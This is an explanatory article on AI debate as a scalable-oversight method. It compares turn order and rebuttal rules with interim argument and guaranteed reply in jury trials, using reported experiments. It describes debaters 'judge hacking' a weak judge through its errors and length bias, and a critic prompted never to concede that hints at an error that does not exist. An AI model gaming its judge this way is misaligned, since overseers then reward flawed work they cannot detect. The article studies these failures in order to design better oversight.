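# Interim argument and guaranteed rebuttal in AI debate

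## What AI debate is and why its timing rules matter

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two models argue for and against an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether to accept it. Researchers devised the method for work that the judge could not check without help. The AI literature also uses "debate" for discussions in which several models exchange views and then vote. Those discussions have no judge and serve a different purpose.

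Developers train language models partly on ratings. A person or a model scores each output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. A rater who cannot follow a long proof, or find the one wrong line in a large program, ends up rewarding work that looks right. "Scalable oversight" refers to training methods meant to keep supervision accurate when the model is more capable than its supervisor. Debate is one such method, and it relies on a second model, about as capable as the first, to find the flaws and present them in a form the judge can check.

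Whether the judge gets that help depends partly on procedural rules, such as who speaks, in what order and how often. For example, a critic who speaks last can make an accusation that nobody answers.

### One debate from solution to verdict

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate from its experiments at Google DeepMind that is short enough to follow in full. In the problem being debated, two numbers x and y satisfy y = ¾x and x^y = y^x. Their sum is a fraction r/s in lowest terms, and the task is to find r + s.

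The proposer, the model that produces and defends the work, took logarithms of both sides and substituted ¾x for y. This gave x = (4/3)^4 = 256/81 and y = (4/3)^3 = 64/27. The sum is 448/81, so the answer is 448 + 81 = 529. The proposer also studied the function ln(t)/t to explain how two different numbers can satisfy the second equation.

The critic, the model that examines the proposer's work and may argue against it, then asked the judge to look carefully at the derivative of ln(t)/t and at the intervals on which the function rises and falls. It called this passage crucial but named no error. The critique matches one of the two prompts that Kenton and colleagues wrote for the critic, under which a critic that finds nothing wrong must not concede and should instead point the judge to the part that most needs attention.

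In its rebuttal, a turn for answering what the other side has just said, the proposer restated the derivative, (1 − ln t)/t², and noted that the function rises until t = e and falls afterwards. This is correct but irrelevant, since the substitution yields 529 without any analysis of the function. The judge, a smaller model with its reasoning switched off, accepted the answer and found no valid challenge in the critique.

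Kenton and colleagues present the case as one in which the rebuttal helped a weak judge reach the right verdict. A single transcript cannot establish that without the same judge's verdict on the solution and critique alone. It does show that, without the rebuttal, the last thing the judge read before the verdict would have been a critique hinting at an error that did not exist.

Letters show the order of turns. In A, only the proposer speaks; in AB, the critic speaks next; in ABA, the proposer then gives a rebuttal. Both debaters in these experiments also reason before they speak, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees that reasoning.

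To measure what the critic contributes, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single large language model (LLM) argues to the judge unopposed. The results depend partly on how the consultant's answer is chosen. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) assigned the consultant the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it produced itself, because making a consultant defend an answer it would reject makes the baseline artificially weak. A gain "over consultancy" is therefore easier to achieve against an assigned consultant than against an open one.

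### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In their game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. The agents may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a false one.

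The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues supported this claim with an argument from complexity theory, but they thought experiments were needed to test whether it holds in any real setting.

Irving and colleagues use an example that shows why the stopping point matters. Asked for the best holiday destination, one agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped listening here would choose it. The first agent replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge now favours Alaska. The second agent answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which puts Bali ahead again. The verdict changes with each reply, and the judge could feel sure each time. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted the debate to end when the losing agent no longer believed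 that another statement would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge felt ready.

Language models of 2018 could not hold such a conversation, so the researchers tested the idea on images. They trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six lit pixels chosen at random, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then used this classifier as the judge of a debate. Two players who could see the whole image claimed different digits, one truthfully and one falsely, and took turns revealing three lit pixels each. The judge chose whichever of the two digits its network rated higher, and it picked the honest player's digit on 88.9% of images. With four pixels instead of six, accuracy rose from 48.2% without debate to 85.2% with it.

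Part of that improvement comes from a change in the question, since the 59.4% score was for guessing among ten digits and the 88.9% score was for choosing between two digits fixed in advance. Irving and colleagues also ran a harder version, in which the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten was wrong. The honest player then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels, which is a fairer comparison with 59.4% and still a clear gain.

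The results also vary with the order of play:

| Pixels revealed | First to move | Honest player wins, liar uncommitted | Honest player wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

In this game, the honest player does better in every row where it moves second and so has the last word. The difference is 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar can adapt its story, but only about 3 when the liar must name its digit at the start.

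The experiment's rules also blocked one kind of honest reply. The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8. An honest player could have refuted the lie by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, but players could reveal only lit pixels. Irving and colleagues suspected that this restriction was why the judge was so easy to persuade.

The experiment showed that adversarial selection of genuine evidence can help a limited judge, but it tells us little about arguments in words. The players could choose pixels misleadingly but could not falsify them. They were also search programs with full access to the judge, able to try thousands of continuations before each move.

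### Reading a debate once, and training on its verdicts

Someone may run a single debate and use the verdict to accept or reject a piece of work, or a developer may run many debates and use the verdicts as reward to train the debaters. Irving and colleagues intended debate for training. They expected that once training was complete, users would take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

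In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model produces outputs, another grades them, and the training algorithm makes highly graded outputs more likely. The grades replace human ratings or an answer key.

Debate adds a critic to this arrangement. In the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues sampled the judge eight times on each debate and averaged the votes. If r is the share of votes for the proposer, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give them 0.75 and 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. In the ABA order, the proposer's rebuttal earns the same reward as its solution. The judge is not trained, so its mistakes persist, and the proposer and critic can discover them during training. Both can then engage in "judge hacking", which means winning the judge's approval through its errors and biases instead of through correct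 work or argument.

The value of a rebuttal depends on whether the debate is used to reach a single verdict or to train a model. A rebuttal that changes hardly any verdicts is a waste of money when someone reads a debate once. It might still be worth its cost in training, for example if it changes which critiques are rewarded. Elasky and colleagues measured only single verdicts and explicitly left open whether rebuttals are valuable in training. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also ran debates without training on them, as a stand-in for the training experiments they wanted to see next.

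### How experiments make a judge weaker

Researchers cannot yet test the case that motivates this work, in which a person judges models whose general ability far exceeds that of humans. Instead, they imitate this gap in ability in one of three ways.

Researchers can hide text from the judge, as in some of the 2024 tasks, where only the debaters read the article. The debaters supported their arguments with quotations, and a tool confirmed that each quotation appeared in the article. Such a judge lacks information but may have no trouble with the reasoning. Debate can then help simply by showing the judge the right passage, and Elasky and colleagues point out that its advantage in earlier studies weakened once judges could see the passage.

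They can use a smaller or older model as judge and show it everything. The size of the gap then depends heavily on the task. When Elasky and colleagues measured how often each model solved problems alone, their debaters beat their judges by 8.5 to 13.2 percentage points on competitive programming. The gaps were far wider on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Both kinds of pairing count as "a weaker judge" in the literature.

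Finally, they can restrict the judge's thinking. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues started with a small judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the maths problems by itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In further runs, they turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it would seldom work out the answer on its own. The debate about x^y = y^x comes from those runs.

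### Two scores for a judge

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of a judge. Suppose that 70 of 100 proposed solutions are correct. A judge who approves everything scores 70% and has detected nothing. The following invented judge does better:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Solution correct | 60 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
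| Solution incorrect | 15 (false positives, FP) | 15 (true negatives, TN) |

Its accuracy is 75%, only five points above the judge who approves everything.

Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class of verdict. Precision is the proportion of the judge's verdicts of that class that are right, and recall is the proportion of the real cases that the judge finds. F1 is low if either of them is low. For "correct", precision is 60/75 and recall is 60/70, so F1 is 0.83. For "incorrect", precision is 15/25 and recall is 15/30, so F1 is 0.55. Macro-F1 is the average of the two class scores, here 0.69. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", an average of 0.41. The two judges are therefore much further apart in macro-F1 than in accuracy, where they differ by five points.

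Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) in their 2026 experiments. It combines all four cells:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the table above, the MCC is (900 − 150) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or about 0.38. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0. If a judge approves everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which by convention also counts as 0. Kenton and colleagues use a fall in MCC during training to measure reward hacking, the broader term for a model exploiting errors in its reward.

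The same judge scores 0.69 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, so figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Both scores require a known right answer, so the experiments use maths, code and puzzles. Neither score reflects that one kind of error does more harm in training than the other. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong solution teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

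### The choices a designer faces

Anyone who designs a debate must decide when the judge hears argument. In the 2026 experiments on maths, code and puzzles, the critic speaks only after the proposer has a complete answer. Irving and colleagues also proposed a separate debate over each action for agents that act in the world step by step. That comes close to what trial lawyers call interim argument, which counsel make to the jury before all the evidence has been presented. AI researchers tend to describe timing in other terms, such as "turns" and "plies" in Kenton and colleagues' work and "speech rounds" in Elasky and colleagues', so relevant evidence may be in papers that never mention the legal term.

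The designer must also decide who may reply to whom. A guaranteed rebuttal would give each side a chance to answer every statement by the other before the verdict. The common turn orders do not provide this. AB leaves the critique unanswered, ABA leaves the proposer's rebuttal unanswered, and simultaneous closing speeches both go unanswered. The 2018 stopping rule would meet the guarantee, since the debate continues until one side has nothing more to say, but a fixed number of turns takes less compute and is easier to train on.

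Irving and colleagues thought legal argument a useful analogy for debate, because experts in court explain technical matters to jurors who don't know the field. It is less clear whether a small language model can judge a debate as a juror would. In early runs without a word limit on critiques, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic won almost every debate by writing more, because the judge favoured long answers.

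## How courts time argument and guarantee a reply

In an ordinary US jury trial, lawyers address the jurors before the evidence begins and again after it ends. In between, jurors may listen to witnesses for weeks without anyone explaining how the testimony fits together. Some courts now let lawyers address the jurors during the evidence as well, but these courts disagree about whether the other side must then have a chance to reply.

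### The ordinary order of a trial

In *Airing Out Jury Trials*, the Kansas federal judge J. Thomas Marten lists the six stages of a traditional jury trial in order: jury selection, opening statements, evidence, closing arguments, the judge's instructions on the law, and deliberation. In an opening statement, each side outlines the evidence it expects to present. Neither side may argue about what the evidence proves until closing arguments.

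The party with the burden of proof calls its witnesses first. That party is the prosecution in a criminal trial and usually the plaintiff in a civil one. The other side can cross-examine each witness straight away, so testimony seldom goes unchallenged for long, but it can only make the challenge by asking questions.

Courts differ over whether the closing arguments or the judge's instructions should come last before deliberation. Many judges now give their instructions first. Marten heard one judge tell a conference that he instructs after the arguments because he wants his own voice to be the last that jurors hear. The judge cited "recency", the tendency for later information to carry more weight. Most of the judges and lawyers Marten heard from in courts that instruct last said instead that they do not want jurors to start deliberating while caught up in the emotion of counsel's speeches.

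### Letting counsel speak during the evidence

With interim argument, the judge usually gives each side a total amount of time and lets counsel decide when to use it. In *Westmoreland v. CBS*, General William Westmoreland's libel suit against the broadcaster, each side had two hours to spread over a 62-day trial. According to the Seventh Circuit Bar Association's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project Final Report* (2008), each side spoke more than 40 times, for about two and a half minutes on average. Counsel typically spoke at the start or end of a witness's direct or cross-examination. Westmoreland withdrew his suit before the jury could decide it, so the case provides no evidence of how interim argument affects a verdict.

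In *Energy Transportation Systems v. Burlington Northern*, a long antitrust trial, each side had six hours for interim argument. The plaintiffs' lawyers explained why they were calling particular witnesses, and the defendants' lawyers told jurors what they would cover in cross-examination. Both sides used the daily transcripts to point out conflicts between testimony and documents, and both explained evidence that hurt their own case.

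Courts also differ on what counsel may say. The Jury Innovations Project's *Pilot Program Manual*, which a committee of Houston lawyers, judges and professors wrote for Texas courts, distinguishes interim statements, in which counsel summarise past evidence or outline what is coming, from interim arguments, in which they press their case much as they would at closing. The committee let each judge choose between the two. The *Manual for Complex Litigation*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, says counsel should help jurors understand and remember the evidence, not argue the case, and suggests that "supplementary opening statements" may be a more accurate name.

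Several authorities accept interim argument without requiring it. Under the American Bar Association's Standard 13(G), from 2005, courts should be open to "mini- or interim openings and closings" as a way of improving jurors' understanding. The committee note to *Rule 51* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure mentions the practice only in passing, to explain a deadline. The rule requires a judge to tell the parties, before "final" jury arguments, what instructions the jury will receive. The drafters specified final arguments because, in complex cases, counsel may also argue during the trial, before the court can settle the instructions.

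Many of the early examples of interim argument come from asbestos litigation. The NYU Civil Jury Project's *Interim Arguments By Counsel* cites the Brooklyn Navy Yard litigation, in which a court tried 79 injury and death claims together and used interim summations to help jurors absorb the evidence. It also cites *Consorti v. Armstrong World Industries*, a 1995 asbestos case in which a federal appeals court listed interim addresses by counsel among the devices that can greatly assist a jury. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment on other grounds.

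A judge in Puerto Rico declined to use interim summations in a 2011 discrimination case, although the jurors faced a month-long break and had asked for help remembering the testimony. The judge reasoned that the case was neither long nor complex, and that only the plaintiffs had called witnesses by then. A summary at that point would have covered only one side's evidence.

### Tennessee's right to respond

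Under the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 44A* (2003), a judge in a civil trial may let counsel address the jury to help it understand evidence that it has heard or will hear. The judge may also set reasonable time limits. But once one lawyer has spoken, the judge "shall permit all counsel to respond to the remarks of any one lawyer".

The advisory commission's comment gives the example of a short explanation of the legal issue that the next two witnesses will address. It also allows limits on content, which the rule's text does not mention.

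Because the rule lets "all counsel" respond, each defendant's lawyer in a trial with three defendants may respond to the plaintiff and also to a co-defendant. Counsel may decline to respond. The rule sets no deadline for the response, so a judge could apparently hear it at once or after the next witness.

Because a response is also a lawyer's remark, the rule read literally would allow a response to the response, and so on without end. In practice, the judge presumably stops the exchange by limiting time. Any guarantee that every statement will be answered has this problem, and the 2018 debate proposal avoided it only by relying on the losing side to stop.

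The Seventh Circuit Bar Association's commission recommended the opposite rule for its own experiment. Counsel could object to an interim statement on the same grounds as to an opening or closing speech, but could not respond to it. The commission wanted to keep trials from becoming too contentious and to stop lawyers from inserting argument into the other side's presentation of evidence. To balance the sides, it recommended an overall time limit for each and a further ten minutes each per week to summarise or preview evidence. A lawyer could answer a particular claim only indirectly or in the closing.

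### When replying is risky

A right to reply is worth less to a party that cannot use it safely. This problem arose in *US v. Yakobowicz* (2005), a prosecution for false tax returns summarised by FindLaw. The trial judge had allowed argumentative summations after each witness, and the federal appeals court for New York vacated the conviction because this denied the defendant a fair trial.

The Jury Innovations Project quotes the court's reasoning. Prosecutors can use a grand jury's subpoenas to gather evidence, while a criminal defendant has limited means of finding out what evidence the prosecution has. The prosecution therefore has a clearer view of the whole case and can plan its evidence around the summations. If a defence lawyer replies by pointing out a gap in the evidence, the next witness may fill it. A lawyer who hints at a defence may later decide not to present it. But a lawyer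 who stays silent lets the prosecution's advantage grow with each summation.

The trial judge had repeatedly warned the jurors not to form opinions too early. The appeals court thought the summations were so inconsistent with this warning that they had probably confused the jury. Judge Sotomayor agreed that the procedure was an error but dissented because she considered it harmless in this case. In *United States v. Nuey*, the Second Circuit later restated its ruling as a bar on "fully argumentative summations" by the government during a criminal trial.

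Appeals courts have been more tolerant in civil cases, where both sides can usually obtain each other's evidence before trial. In *ACandS v. Godwin*, a Maryland asbestos case that consolidated 8,555 individual actions, the defendants complained on appeal that the plaintiffs had used interim argument to return repeatedly to punitive damages and the most inflammatory facts. Maryland's highest court held that the trial judge could reasonably find that the benefits outweighed the problems. It noted with approval that he had often reminded the jurors, without being asked, that interim argument was not evidence.

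### Opinions from seventeen trials

Much of the evidence for interim statements comes from the Seventh Circuit project. Between October 2005 and April 2008, federal judges in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin tested several jury reforms in 50 trials, 17 of which included interim statements. Judges, lawyers and jurors then completed questionnaires. Participants in trials without interim statements answered some of the same questions hypothetically.

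| Answer | Trials with interim statements | Trials without them (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Judges: jurors' understanding increased | 83% | 4% |
| Judges: efficiency decreased | 8% | 64% |
| Judges: fairness increased | 50% | 4% |
| Jurors: neither previews nor summaries useful | 8% | 31% |

The Seventh Circuit Bar Association concluded that over 80% of jurors found the statements helpful, and that over 85% of judges would permit the statements again and thought jurors had understood the case better. Its tables give 88% for permitting them again but 83% for better understanding. Most of the judges' percentages are close to multiples of one twelfth, so they probably come from about a dozen answers.

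The jurors' enthusiasm looks weaker on closer inspection. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave interim statements average scores only slightly above the midpoint of 4: 4.7 for understanding the evidence, 4.7 for recalling it during deliberation, 5.0 for staying focused and 4.5 for making it more interesting. The commission also reported that over 90% of jurors found the statements helpful when counsel used them to introduce or summarise evidence, but that figure counts everyone who did not choose "neither" when asked which use was most helpful.

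Using the practice may have improved some sceptical judges' opinions of it, which would explain the contrast with judges who did not use it. An equally possible explanation is that judges who already expected the statements to help had more reason to allow them. The survey did not question the same judges before and after they tried the practice.

All of these are opinions about comprehension. The project did not test what jurors had understood, and it had no independent way of knowing which verdicts were right. Twelve percent of jurors said interim statements had affected their verdict, but jurors may be poor judges of what influenced them, so the true share could be higher or lower. The survey provides no evidence about a guaranteed reply, because the recommended procedure ruled out replies.

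The commission strongly recommended interim statements for trials lasting more than a week. But 18 of the 26 project trials whose length it tabulated lasted five days or less. Its recommendation therefore applies to somewhat longer trials than most of those it observed.

Interim summaries remain rare. *An Empirical Study on Jury Trial Innovations* (Susman and Jolly, 2017) cites a 2015 survey that found them in only 1% of civil trials. In a 2016 survey of 936 attorneys, 9.1% had experience with them. Four of the 21 judges who advised the NYU project had allowed them.

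### Objections to interim argument

Susman and Jolly see the added time as the only possible objection to interim statements. They reply that lawyers who can tell the jury directly why a witness matters will repeat themselves less and have less reason to disguise arguments as questions. The Seventh Circuit judges who had allowed interim statements lean towards this view, since 42% thought efficiency had increased and another 42% saw no effect. But these are impressions, and the commission did not compare the length of similar trials with and without interim statements.

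The Maryland and New York cases point to a more serious objection, that counsel may present argument as explanation. For example, a lawyer might tell jurors, "The next witness will show you how the company ignored the warnings." The sentence previews testimony, but it also asserts that there were warnings and that the company ignored them. The *Manual for Complex Litigation* confines counsel to explanation, which leaves the judge to enforce an unclear distinction. Tennessee's rule relies less on that distinction, because opposing counsel can immediately tell the jury what is wrong with the preview.

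Another worry is that a persuasive interim speech could settle a juror's view before the other side has called a witness. Marten quotes an article by Judge William Schwarzer, who wrote that the opinions jurors form early in a trial often become their decisions later.

The closest evidence against this worry comes from research on a different reform, which lets jurors discuss the evidence among themselves during the trial. Susman and Jolly cite studies in which these jurors followed the instruction to reserve judgment and seemed to settle on a winner no earlier than jurors who couldn't discuss the evidence. But fellow jurors aren't arguing for a client, and jurors may not reserve judgment as well when a skilled advocate addresses them after every witness.

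### Who speaks last at closing

Under Rule 29.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, the government gives its closing argument first, the defence gives its own, and the government then gives a rebuttal. The drafters explained in their note that a defendant should know the arguments actually made for conviction before deciding whether and how to answer them. When Congress reviewed the rule in 1975, the House Judiciary Committee added that a prosecutor who waives the first speech should also lose the rebuttal. Otherwise, the prosecutor could save the whole argument for the rebuttal, when the defence can no longer answer it.

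The usual justification for giving the government the last word is its burden of proof. It must persuade every juror beyond reasonable doubt, while the defence need only raise a reasonable doubt. Civil courts commonly let the plaintiff open and close for the same reason. In North Carolina, however, a criminal defendant who introduces no evidence has the right to make the final argument, even though the government still bears the burden of proof.

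Under the federal order, each side can answer the other's main speech, but the defence has no automatic right to answer the rebuttal. The ABA order in AI debate likewise leaves A's second speech unanswered. Courts reduce the risk that new points go unanswered by expecting prosecutors to confine the rebuttal to points the defence raised, and a judge can allow the defence a further reply if the prosecutor raises something new.

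Whether speaking last is an advantage depends on how jurors combine what they hear. Judge Richard Posner, in a dissent that the Jury Innovations Project quotes, wrote that after a very long trial the closing arguments probably erase jurors' earlier impressions. Psychologists have tried to determine more precisely when later information outweighs earlier information.

### A model of how order changes belief

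Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed that people start from their current belief and adjust it as each new item arrives:

S_k = S_{k−1} + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

Here S_k is the strength of belief after item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_{k−1} is the strength just before it. s(x_k) is how strongly the person thinks the item supports or undermines the claim, R is the reference point for that assessment, and w_k is the weight the item receives. When people treat items as evidence for or against a claim, R is 0 and s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1.

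The weight w_k depends on the person's current belief, S_{k−1}. It is β(1 − S_{k−1}) for a supporting item and αS_{k−1} for an opposing one. The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, express how sensitive the person is to opposing and supporting evidence respectively. When a juror is almost convinced, further support can therefore add little to their belief, but one good objection can reduce it a lot.

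Suppose that a juror begins a civil case at 0.5 and has full sensitivity, so α = β = 1. The plaintiff has two arguments worth +0.4 each, and the defendant has one worth −0.6. If the plaintiff speaks first, belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the defendant then replies, it falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.28. The three possible orders give these results:

| Order of arguments | After the first | After the second | After the third |
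|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff, plaintiff, defendant | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Plaintiff, defendant, plaintiff | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Defendant, plaintiff, plaintiff | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The order of speech changes the verdict only when it moves belief across the required threshold. A civil plaintiff normally wins if the claim is more likely true than not. With the same three arguments, the plaintiff loses if the defendant speaks last and wins in the other two orders. A criminal jury would need a belief far above 0.71, so no order would produce a conviction.

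Now suppose the juror waits until the end and adjusts only once. Hogarth and Einhorn write this as S_k = S_0 + w_k [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R], where s(x_1, …, x_k) is a combined assessment of all the items. If s is a plain average, it equals (0.4 + 0.4 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.07. The weight is 0.5, so belief ends at about 0.53 whatever order the items come in.

The step-by-step formula also shows when order matters most. With one supporting item of strength p and one opposing item of strength n, belief ends αβpn higher when the supporting item comes second, whatever the starting belief. If the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6 and α and β are both 1, the difference is 0.24. It is largest when both sides have strong arguments and disappears when either side's argument has no strength. If all the items point the same way, this version of the model predicts no order effect.

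Order can still affect a judgment made only at the end of a sequence. For short series of simple items judged this way, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted primacy, where earlier items carry more weight. If the juror in the example counted the first argument twice, belief would end at about 0.58 with the plaintiff first and 0.45 with the defendant first, so the defendant would want to speak first.

Hogarth and Einhorn also expected people to update step by step when the items of evidence are complex, even if nobody asks for a judgment until the end, which favours later speakers. In a long series, however, people may pay less attention as they go on, which favours earlier speakers. A trial is both long and complex, so the model gives no single prediction for it. Interim argument could strengthen any advantage of speaking later by encouraging jurors to update their views after each witness, but the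 Seventh Circuit questionnaires did not test this.

### Order effects in mock trials

In *Order of Presentation at Trial*, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) used mock jurors to test the effects of which side presented its case first and whether each side placed its strong evidence early or late. The side that presented second had an advantage. In a real criminal trial, this effect would help the defence during witness testimony, since its case comes second, and the prosecution at closing, since it gives the rebuttal.

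Later mock-trial studies also found a recency effect. Furnham (1986), in *The Robustness of the Recency Effect*, found it with legal evidence. Costabile and Klein (2005), in *Finishing Strong*, found that mock jurors were more likely to convict when incriminating evidence came late in the trial rather than early, and linked the difference to what the jurors remembered. These simulations were much shorter than real trials, so they cannot show how large the effect would be after weeks of testimony and a full deliberation.

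An older experiment suggests that the gaps between speeches matter as much as their order. Miller and Campbell (1959), in *Recency and Primacy in Persuasion*, gave students an edited transcript of a damages trial, with each side's case in a separate block. The first side had the advantage when students took in one block straight after the other and gave their opinions a week later. The second side had the advantage when a week separated the blocks and students gave their opinions immediately after the second. A prosecutor's rebuttal after a long trial is closer to the second arrangement, because jurors may have heard the defence witnesses days earlier and will begin deliberating soon after the prosecutor finishes.

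## Deciding whether to hear argument during the task

In interim argument over unfinished work, an AI judge can rule during the task as well as at the end, whereas a jury that hears argument in the middle of a trial still gives only one verdict, at the end. If a model is moving a company's records to a new database in ten stages, for example, the judge could hear the proposer and the critic after each stage and decide whether the work may continue.

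In most debate experiments, the work is complete before the argument starts, so "interim" can only mean that the judge takes part between the debaters' turns, by asking questions or stating how likely each side is to be right. Researchers have tested this kind of judge directly. For unfinished work, the closest experiments use a critic that interrupts an agent, but no judge decides whether the critic is right.

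### Questions and running beliefs

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people. They recruited 19 participants at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates from the debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one.

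The judge began by stating a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and from then on the judge and the two debaters took turns. A speech could contain up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. On each turn, the judge could ask questions or demand evidence and had to give an updated probability, which both debaters saw. The judge also decided when to stop, and earned this score:

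S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continues twice scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42 after ending 80% sure of the right answer, and −2.32 − 0.10 = −2.42 after ending 80% sure of the wrong one. The rule rewards honest probabilities and penalizes each extra round.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, where the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance.

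The judge could ask questions in every condition, so the study shows the value of an opponent but not of the questions. Earlier experiments on the same set of stories found no benefit from debates of one or two turns. Michael and colleagues suspected that judge interaction partly explained their better result, but their debates were also longer, and the earlier judges could skim the story.

The running probabilities do show how some debates went wrong. In 25% of the debates with a wrong verdict (only about six debates), the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8% (about two), the judge had switched to a different answer and stopped immediately. In all of these, the debaters had no chance to answer the reasoning that decided the case. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first one and after any change of preference. This rule would extend the guaranteed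 reply to cover the judge's own reasoning.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did isolate the effect of interaction. GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters in three-round debates on the same kind of reading task, and a second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech. In the standard version, a person judged the finished transcript, while in the interactive version the judge could also comment or ask questions between rounds. In total, 21 judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions, divided between debate and consultancy in both versions.

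Human judges were equally accurate in standard and interactive debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. When they reviewed the debates that judges got wrong, they found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of them and had failed to address a judge's concern in only 5%. Questions may not have improved accuracy because the debater often could not find the passage that answered them.

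When GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters in a test on 400 questions, accuracy fell for every language-model judge that Khan and colleagues tried. In consultancy, however, accuracy rose over additional rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that questioning made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant, so questions may be more useful when nobody opposes the speaker.

All of these models are now old. Elasky and colleagues tried judge questions again in preliminary runs with the newer Qwen3.5-122B, found no significant effect on accuracy and left them out of their main experiments. These runs cannot rule out a small benefit, but no comparison so far gives a designer a good reason to add judge questions when the work is finished and a critic has already examined it.

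### Critics that interrupt an agent

An AI agent acts, observes the result and then chooses its next action, so its errors can do damage long before there is a finished product to debate. No experiment found so far compares interim with end-only argument between a proposer and a critic before a judge on the same task. The closest evidence is from *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues at the company Writer, 2026), which tested a critic that intervenes while the agent is working.

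A small model, the critic, was trained to predict whether an agent would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it rated the failing run's step as riskier about 94% of the time. In some runs, when the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the system undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. In others, it left the action in place and added a warning. An agent had at most 15 actions per task, and the critic could intervene at most three times.

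On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the intervention never helped. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly. The last two columns are estimates of that percentage with perfect knowledge, used either to intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail or to choose the better of two finished runs.

| Agent | No critic | Best result with the critic | Interrupting with perfect foresight | Choosing perfectly between two finished runs |
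|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues. The disruption rate d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it spoils. If a share p of tasks fails without the critic, the change in the success rate is:

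p × r − (1 − p) × d

The critic therefore helps only when p exceeds d/(r + d). In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of these tasks by itself, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. In the full test of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% in the best of four settings. Vasudev and colleagues treat this as evidence of the effect's direction, not its exact size. The estimate of d is especially uncertain because the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks in each run.

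Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the success rate was 51% when the critic chose when to intervene and 49% when the same number of interventions came at random moments. Nearly all the harm came from interventions on the agent's first two steps, when it was often about to give a correct answer. A single reversal could make it abandon that answer and start an unnecessary search, which triggered further interventions.

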